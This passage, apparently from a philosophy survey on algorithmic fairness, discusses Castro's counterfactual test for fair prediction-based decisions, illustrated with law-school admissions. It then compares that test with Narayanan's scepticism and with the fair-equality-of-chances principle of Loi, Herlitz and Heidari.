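Castro tries to save the connection with Broome by considering counterfactual cases. In his main example, a law school admits applicants whose predicted first-year average is above 3.7. A white man with an undergraduate average of 3.5 and an admissions test score of 150 has a prediction of 3.8, so he gets in. A hypothetical Black woman is equally capable and conscientious, but her average is 3.0 and her score is 145 because of the effects of her race and gender. Her prediction is 3.5, so the school rejects her. The system is unfair because it treats people differently when they differ only in ways that don't affect their claims.

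This test does not require anyone to have an intermediate chance, so it works for deterministic programs. But for the same reason, it can't replace a lottery. A school that measured ability perfectly and always admitted the most able applicants would pass the test, yet a slightly less able applicant would have no chance.

To handle claims of different strengths, Castro uses the idea that a bad outcome is riskier when it happens in more of the situations close to the actual one. Suppose people with stronger claims each have two lottery tickets and the others each have one. Even if determinism is true and the winner is already settled, those with two tickets win in more of the nearby situations. A program could imitate this by making its mistakes easy to avoid for people with strong claims.

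He compares two admissions rules that are equally accurate overall. One uses each applicant's two best scores out of three tests, and the other uses only the parents' education. A good applicant who fails under the first rule could easily have passed on another day. Under the second she could hardly have passed, because her parents' education would have been the same. This difference explains well why the second rule is worse, and it fits Spiekermann's view that a loser should be able to see how she might have won. It is less helpful for setting odds, because to give one person twice the chance of another, we would have to count or measure nearby situations. It is unclear how to do that for a person's test results, let alone for a defendant's whole history.

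Castro acknowledges that the alternative also has practical limits. We can observe a group's error rate but not what would have happened to a particular person, so the rates remain useful as evidence of unfair influence. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical, and thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. With COMPAS, for instance, a judge decides what to do with the prediction, so even a program that gave everyone the right chance of a correct score would not give them the right chance of release.

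The law school example also has to assume that only capability and conscientiousness matter, because Castro leaves open what grounds a claim. If overcoming hardship also strengthens a claim to a place, the Black applicant may have a stronger claim than the white applicant, and treating them alike would be unfair to her. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, proposes a rival principle that does not rely on Broome but leaves the same question open. It says that a decision rule should give the same prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. The law school would have to decide whether hardship is one of those features before it could use either test.
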